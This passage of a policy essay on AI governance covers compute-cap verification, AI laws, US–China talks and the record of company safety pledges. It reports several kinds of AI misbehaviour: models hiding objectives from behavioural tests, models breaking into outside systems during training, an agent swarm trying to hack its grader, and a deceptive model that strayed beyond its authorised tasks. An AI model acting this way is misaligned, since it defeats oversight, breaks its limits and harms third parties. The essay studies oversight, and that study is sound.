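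Distillation seems to favor a common rule over export controls. Followers can use it to copy only what a leader has already built, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it leaves developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. If the leading companies stopped at a treaty's limit, their followers would have nothing stronger to copy.

### How inspectors could check a limit on compute

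To enforce a cap on training compute, a treaty body would need to know how many chips exist, where they are and what they are being used for. No single method can provide all this information, so the proposals combine several.

Counting AI chips starts at the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Their records could give a nearly complete count of new chips made outside China, and inspectors could count output at Chinese factories. The count would have to be accurate. If factories had made ten million H100s and 2 percent were unaccounted for, those 200,000 chips, running together at 40 percent of their top speed, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. That is almost five times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4.

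But anyone who assembled 200,000 chips would need about 280 megawatts of electricity, as much as 200,000 American homes use. Satellite images can show a site of that size, with its cooling equipment and power lines, usually during construction. Epoch AI keeps a public database of large data centres based on satellite images and building permits. When it opened in November 2025, it covered about 15 percent of the AI compute that chip companies had delivered. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better. A site with 1,000 chips needs only 1.4 megawatts and looks like many other buildings, but it would take almost eight years to do the same calculation.

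States would also declare where their chips are. The strictest draft treaties would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. This limit is cautious, because 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Timing a chip's reply to a signal from a trusted server could help confirm where the chip is. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia had built optional software of this kind by December 2025, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a Senate proposal that would have the government track exported chips. A chip that is switched off can't reply, but inspectors could use missing replies to decide where to look.

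Inspectors could then visit and compare serial numbers with the declaration. A random sample would be enough. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing, the chance of finding at least one gap after *n* random checks is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1 percent missing, 300 checks give a 95 percent chance, however large the total stock. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also proposes that inspectors work beside a laboratory's staff and question them. It compares running a secret training job under these conditions to taking off unnoticed by air-traffic control. The comparison is convincing for declared sites. At undeclared ones, inspectors would depend on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, as they have in older arms agreements.

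The last step is to check what the declared chips computed, and Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for this in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, rerun short stretches of the recorded training, and check whether the fingerprints matched. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of a country's chips for a month, checking 300 chips that month would again give a 95 percent chance of including at least one that took part.

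| Method | Exists now | Prototype or not yet built | What it could reveal | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production records | Chip makers' own books | An international register | Large batches of missing chips | Months |
| Power use and imagery | Commercial satellites and a partial public database | A reliable worldwide search | Sites that use tens of megawatts or more | Often during construction |
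| Declared inventories | Company records and optional location software | Location checks that an owner can't fake | Chips that have moved or gone silent | Minutes to days |
| Inspections | Occasional checks under export law | A permanent body of AI inspectors | Missing chips at declared sites | At the next visit |
| Records of computation | Ordinary data-centre logs and security features on some chips | Records that a hostile government can't falsify | Forbidden training on declared chips | About a month, with monthly checks |

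The last two columns are rough estimates based on how the methods work, because nobody has tested the methods against a government determined to cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues concluded in a 2025 RAND report that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of verification, but that many of the technologies still had to be built or tested under attack. It is also getting harder to tell training from ordinary use, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. During this training, the chips spend most of their time generating text, as they do when serving customers.

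Export enforcement has been much slower than these estimates. US officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, in 2024. They asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's sites the next month. In November 2026, the US treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had acted too late, and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News. Better sensors would not have removed that reason for delay, but a treaty could reduce it by setting the response to a violation in advance.

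Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and disadvantageous enough that compliance makes sense. Governments could test whether they can meet that standard before they agree on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped later arms control. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try to fool each other's monitoring equipment in an ordinary data centre.

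### What a cap on compute leaves free

A cap on compute does not stop researchers from finding better algorithms. The transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, is an example. Its inventors trained their larger model in 2017 on eight chips in three and a half days. The training used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a fiftieth of the lowest threshold in the treaty proposals since 2023.

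Peter Barnett of MIRI studied how typical this was in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. Half of them would have stayed within a limit of eight H100s, and half within a limit on total computation equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concluded that compute limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

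His method could overestimate or underestimate the computing power an innovation needs. Some inventors used large clusters because they had them and could have managed with less. But a small experiment may have followed from a problem that somebody noticed in a large model, and developers often can't tell whether an idea is worth adopting until they try it at scale. Among innovations that used significant resources, the amount required doubled every year.

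*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for optimism about caps. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested the main innovations on small models and found a gain of less than tenfold. Including other innovations, whose effects they estimated from published research, brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from improvements that grow with the size of the model, above all the switch to transformers. A cap that kept models small would therefore also prevent much of the gain from new algorithms.

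The higher estimate, a gain of 22,000 times in 11 years, means that efficiency doubled about every nine months. The lower estimate, a hundredfold gain, means that it doubled about every 20 months. If efficiency kept improving at the faster rate, then after four years under a fixed cap, developers could do what now takes about 40 times the permitted compute. At the slower rate, they could do what now takes about five times the permitted compute. To keep capability constant, the treaty would have to lower its cap by the same factor. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers want to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months.

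AI systems that do research could speed this up, although they need chips too. Economists disagree about whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated this from the records of four leading developers and found that labour could easily replace compute in one reasonable version of their model, but hardly at all in another. A compute cap is therefore likely to gain some years, but nobody knows how many. To gain more, states would have to restrict research itself, which needs so few chips that satellites and production records would be of little help in detecting it.

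### Counting calculations does not prove safety

All these methods measure how much computation a developer used, so they could miss a dangerous model trained within the limit or flag a harmless one trained above it. If a treaty allowed large models that had passed a safety check, inspectors would need to examine the models themselves. Most current checks are behavioural, meaning that testers give a model tasks and observe what it does.

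*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model without one. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If deceptive and honest models would always pass, a pass leaves the chance at 10 percent, however many tests the inspector runs. If the tests would catch half of all deceptive models and never flag an honest one, a pass lowers it to about 5 percent.

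The problem is practical as well as logical, because researchers have found that some models can tell a test from real use. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's version of a common rule of thumb, that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is not the same as helping a novice make a weapon. The problem weakens the first half of this rule, which holds only if the model performed as well as it could on the test.

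Behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability or that it treats groups of people unequally, and Seth and Sankarapu consider them sufficient for claims of that kind. A treaty could safely use a bad result to block a model, but a good result should not be enough to approve one.

Inspectors might learn more by looking inside the model. In experiments that Seth and Sankarapu describe, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. If a detector did as well at judging whole models, a pass would lower the inspector's 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. That is doubtful, because the researchers knew which answers were deceptive when they built the detectors, and inspectors would not. Seth and Sankarapu say these methods are not yet mature enough to prove safety.

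Inspectors also lack the necessary access. Seth and Sankarapu compared what developers are expected to show under seven laws and international frameworks with what independent testers can examine. Testers could not check everything under any of the seven, though Singapore's scheme came closest. One way to protect trade secrets is to let inspectors run agreed detectors on the developer's premises and take away only the results.

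## AI laws and diplomacy so far

Governments have begun to demand some of the access that inspectors lack. The European Union, China, South Korea and three American states have passed binding rules on AI. Most of these rules govern what developers disclose and which products they release, and none limits the capability of the models that companies may train. Talks between the United States and China have moved quickly since September 2026, but neither country has agreed to limit its own developers.

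### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since August 2025, such a company has had to document its model, publish a summary of the training data, and tell firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Most leading developers signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

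Nobody could punish violations of these duties for the first year. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, have the model withdrawn, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. European competition cases routinely take years, so four months is too short to judge whether these powers deter anyone.

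The Act exempts military uses, as well as research and testing done before a model reaches the market. In its guidance, the Commission expects developers of the largest models to manage risks from the start of the main training run, but only for models they intend to put on the market. The Act generally doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. This is a serious gap if the most dangerous period is when AI takes over AI research.

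California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates slightly more of what happens inside the laboratory. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and those with over $500 million in yearly revenue have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in using their models in-house. The law also protects employees who report dangers. An earlier Californian bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

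New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so their future is uncertain.

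China requires companies to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. The national testing standard calls for at least 1,000 sample questions, and a model must answer 90 percent of them acceptably. Many of the questions concern political content, so a pass is little evidence that humans would keep control of the model. Services that are not open to the mainland public are exempt. A separate rule from December 2023 does cover some research. It requires an ethics review and a second opinion from outside experts for projects on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger health or safety. This rule is the closest existing law to the review boards that Yampolskiy proposed, though it covers only listed kinds of project.

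South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. It exempts AI used only for defence or national security. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

| Law | Duties began | What it mainly governs | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2025 | Disclosure and release | Research before release, in-house models, military uses |
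| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Disclosure, including some in-house risks | Models below 10²⁶ FLOP, with fewer duties for smaller companies |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Disclosure | Smaller companies |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Disclosure, with audits from 2028 | Smaller companies |
| China's generative AI rules | August 2023 | Release to the public | Research and in-house use |
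| China's ethics review | December 2023 | Some research projects | Projects outside the listed fields |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Risk management and labelling | Defence and national security |

The penalties differ enormously. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could owe the EU $1.5 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about ten minutes of that company's revenue, and South Korea's maximum of about $20,000 equals 13 seconds. Small fines can still matter if they bring bad publicity, but they can't outweigh the profit from an early release.

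Compute thresholds also leave out capable models. None of the six models that Epoch AI compared reached 10²⁶ FLOP, and the two Chinese models fell below the EU's lower threshold. Developers have since trained larger models, and the European Commission can add smaller models to its list if they are dangerous enough.

### Accidents before release

In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records were accessed. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not have covered this incident.

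Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the second, which he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Because nobody was hurt, a law like California's SB 53 might not have required a report of the incident that did most to change Amodei's mind. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. Otherwise the developer must report it only if the model deceived the developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Airline crews, by contrast, report near misses as well as accidents.

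### What is known of their effects

Nobody has shown that any of these laws has lowered the risk of catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that most risk management was still voluntary and that evidence of how well it works in practice was limited. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a great deal of AI legislation and little consensus about best practice. The paper's tool for comparing AI policies scores how much each one emphasises goals such as safety or national security, and by design does not assess whether the policy works.

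Published safety frameworks are the easiest effect to count, but it is hard to show that the law caused them. The international report counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and most had already promised to do so. This is the selection effect again, because legislators wrote into law what the more careful companies were already doing. The law's own effect would show up in companies that had refused to publish a framework before the law required it, or that would have weakened theirs without the law.

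Incident reports will eventually be more informative, but there is no official public count yet because California does not have to start publishing its yearly anonymised summaries until January 2027. As in aviation, a rising count could reflect better reporting as well as greater danger.

Companies have withheld AI products from Europe, though mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months later than in most countries, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. Apple delayed its AI features there until 2025 and blamed competition rules. In 2024 Meta kept its new image-reading models out of the EU during a dispute over privacy. All of this happened before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. These cases show that strict rules can delay a release in one region, but customers elsewhere got the same products on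 time, so the delays did not slow development.

The best measurement of a sudden restriction's effects comes from Italy, whose privacy regulator caused ChatGPT to be blocked for about four weeks in 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italian programmers with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy began using tools that evade blocks. A ban on using a model is evidently easy to get around when the model still runs abroad.

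Investment figures are even harder to interpret. American AI companies attracted several times as much private money as European ones before the AI Act existed, so the Act can't have caused the gap. To show that the Act had an effect, researchers would need to find that investment changed more in companies near its thresholds than in similar companies elsewhere.

### The companies ask for more

During 2026, several AI developers began asking for stricter laws than governments wanted to pass. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal that would require developers of the most capable models to test for catastrophic risks and bring in outside evaluators. According to The Decoder, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and the government could block risky models. Officials would rate and assign the evaluators to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. According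 to Quartz (2026), fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with each violation, and state laws would stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as strict.

OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the proposal much more detailed about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. Such a regime would need those measurements, thresholds and assessors to work, and most of them don't exist yet.

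In the July letter, employees of frontier companies asked Washington for the means to slow AI research. In a September letter, the New York State Assembly (2026) took the unusual step of asking the companies themselves to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

Amodei went further than the employees that month and called for a slowdown, though not a halt to training. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He says a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them. He now thinks an extra year or two with current models could greatly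 reduce the danger. His argument addresses the worry that safety researchers need advanced models to study, but his company already has such models, so it loses less by slowing down than a company still trying to build them.

PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. By late October, lawmakers saw AI leaders as a growing political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). At the end of November, Amodei proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. Under his proposal, developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits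 on the same day. OpenAI's leaders wanted laboratories to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

The waiting period is the part most likely to slow research. If developers went through four generations of models in an 18-month takeoff, waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 8 to 12 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

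David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that already employs evaluators would comply more cheaply than its rivals. But captured rules usually burden small competitors, and the state laws put their heaviest duties on the largest companies. A federal law that did the same would be hard to explain as a barrier to newcomers. Sacks's objection would be stronger if the final thresholds or the choice of evaluators favoured the companies that had asked for the law.

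### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, but they stalled after one round. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 talks are therefore partly a restart.

The talks restarted quickly. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was open to discussing shared risks. Four days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents, leaving chip controls out of the talks, as Stanciuc (2026) described in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that Trump and Xi's Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.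 Late that night, the White House announced one. The two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI, open a channel for reporting incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The statements were short and did not fully match. The American version used the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version used "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had defined which incidents would justify using the channel. Bessent later said the United States also wanted to discuss pre-release checks and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither.

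*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, gives a Chinese view of what should follow. Negotiators ran out of time in September and left the details for November, when they would need to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how fast, and what happens to a side that doesn't report. A penalty for not reporting would give the channel the enforcement that most treaties outside trade lack.

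The two governments achieved much less in November. By the 17th they had not announced a separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and agreed that AI should have "minimum guardrails", but Trump said they had not discussed what that meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said both sides wanted a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Writing for Caixin on 24 November, Abiri suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

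Trump has refused to slow American AI down. A week after the September agreement, when he was promoting the voluntary White House Accord, The Star reported that he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). In Shenzhen he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. At the September summit, Xi had called for keeping AI under human control (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

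The moratorium model predicts the reverse, that a frontrunner should find a pause easier to accept than a laggard does. Trump may fear catastrophe less than Xi does, or think that America's lead would not survive a pause. Xi also gives up little by taking his position, because a limit on the best models would mostly bind American companies until Chinese ones caught up. China's willingness to accept inspectors would be better evidence of its intentions than a speech.

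### Can negotiators keep up?

Governments have usually needed years to agree on rules for a new technology:

| Process | Start | Latest step | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Power to fine general-purpose developers, August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 2013 | Decision to start developing rules, November 2026 | 13 years |
| US–Chinese talks on AI risk | First round, May 2024 | Undefined "minimum guardrails", November 2026 | 2 years 6 months |
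| California SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 1 year |

The EU's process took more than three times as long as the full-speed takeoff in Gan's model. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. A long negotiation may also produce little. In the weapons talks, the governments that met in Geneva in November gave experts two years to write a text and left open whether it would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

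AI has changed much faster than the laws and diplomacy meant to govern it. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, observes that models could hardly program four years earlier but now do most of the programming at the leading AI developers. Carvão and colleagues describe the resulting problem as the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can steer a technology early on, when they don't yet know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, it is too widespread to change easily.

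Sceptics can reasonably conclude that a binding treaty is not achievable. After three meetings in one year, the two presidents have a channel but no agreed rules for using it, and they have not defined their guardrails. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the last of those meetings. If the two governments can't yet define a serious incident, they are far from agreeing on inspections of each other's data centres.

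The events of September support a more hopeful view. In nine days, Washington went from being open to talks to announcing an agreement, and several company leaders came to support limits that the industry had long resisted. The weapons talks were slow partly because many governments had to agree, while an AI treaty could begin with two. California passed its law in one year, and one of its state senators told 玉渊谭天 that the state could build trust and common rules with China while Washington moved slowly. California can't sign a treaty with China by itself, but the two could adopt similar safety standards.

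The speed of the September agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agreement required so little. A hotline barely counts as deep cooperation by the test Downs and colleagues proposed, since neither side has to give up anything it wants. Within a week, Trump also rejected further cooperation on safety. Governments that change their minds this fast might sign a serious agreement after a frightening incident, but might abandon it just as fast. Negotiators could improve the odds by agreeing on definitions and testing inspection methods now, so that they could sign an agreement even if governments were willing only briefly. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

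## The record of company pledges and technical safety research

AI companies began making safety promises to governments in 2023, before most AI laws took effect, so pledges have a longer record than laws. Technical safety research has a longer record still. To work, both need the same four links as a legal rule: adoption, compliance, changed conduct and lower total risk.

### Promises made to governments

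Between July 2023 and July 2024, the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from 16 companies. The commitments included letting outsiders attack their models to find flaws, labeling AI-made images and sound, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two people separately scored all the answers and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the team then settled the rest.

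The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which signed last, scored lowest, with 13 percent. Companies did best on promises that demanded little of them. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps to promote them. The average for guarding model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies showed no evidence of doing it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

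A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and a company has good reason to keep its security measures secret. Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, but half of the 16 make no models that produce either. The scores also show signs of the selection effect. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments. The study does not show that the commitments changed any company's behaviour.

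At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would set its risk thresholds in advance. Read literally, this committed each company to a moratorium on its own work if its tests showed that the risks were too high. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, included 12 published company policies and showed that several signatories of the Seoul commitments had none.

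Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded those 12 policies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Low scores are not very surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best provision any of its peers had already written for each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

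Most of the policies say that the company "may consider" a pause, or will pause "as appropriate", and leave the decision to its executives. Nine of the 12 contain no commitment to look for kinds of danger that nobody has yet listed. None guarantees that outside testers can publish their findings without interference. Stelling and colleagues graded the written policies, so a company may behave better or worse than its score.

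### Promises that became expensive

Some companies weakened their policies within a year or two. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. In the August version, xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's older framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the newer one gives no number. The newer framework also lets the company justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors already impose.

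The most important change was at Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it since 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

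Anthropic (2026) also published a review of what the old policy had achieved, the best available inside account of how a pledge affects a company. The policy led Anthropic to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the policy's first version.

Other parts of the plan failed. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such trials end.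 Some protections for later levels may also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. A RAND report that Anthropic cites says that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

This account comes from the company itself, but it fits the pattern Downs and colleagues described for treaties. Anthropic kept the promise while that was easy and rewrote it before it required a real sacrifice. Its explanation also supports a common rule, because it implies that Anthropic would accept the limit if its rivals had to. The revised policy therefore has two lists, one of measures the company will take whatever others do and one of measures it recommends for the whole industry.

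The latest independent ratings suggest that Anthropic was not unusual. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 2026. They gave no company more than a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. The scores from the three studies can be compared for five American developers:

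| Developer | White House commitments with public evidence, end of 2024 | Framework's score for risk governance, 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for preventing existential catastrophe, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 49% | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 35% | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 12% | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | 15% | D+ | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F | F |

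Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its fears. Mistral complained that the method penalises models that anyone can download. A stricter or more lenient panel would have given different grades, but readers can check the finding about pauses by comparing the old and new policies.

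Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which has one of the strictest AI laws. Its rank is a poor test of the law, because the graders stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could fine anyone under it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Companies that train frontier models should set up four layers of control:

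1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

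The accord goes further than some signatories' earlier pledges. The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia contained no commitment to internal audits of risk management, according to Stelling and colleagues. The accord also covers training, which most AI laws do not. If all six companies carried it out, outsiders would learn of dangerous behaviour earlier than they do now.

But no company faces a penalty for ignoring the accord, and it sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings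 months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This was a bad sign for the first two layers, which work only if managers listen to their own staff.

The third layer, outside evaluation, is weak without government penalties behind it. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing can still embarrass a company, but only if the company lets the evaluator publish.

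### Two companies hold back

Companies have sometimes restrained themselves without any agreement. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

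OpenAI gave up a product launch in the middle of a race, which is good evidence that internal standards can change what a company does. The effect on the race was small, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Cancelling a release also does not keep a model out of the laboratory, where several of the year's worst incidents began.

Anthropic's restraint applied earlier in development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are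 rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new model for capability research.

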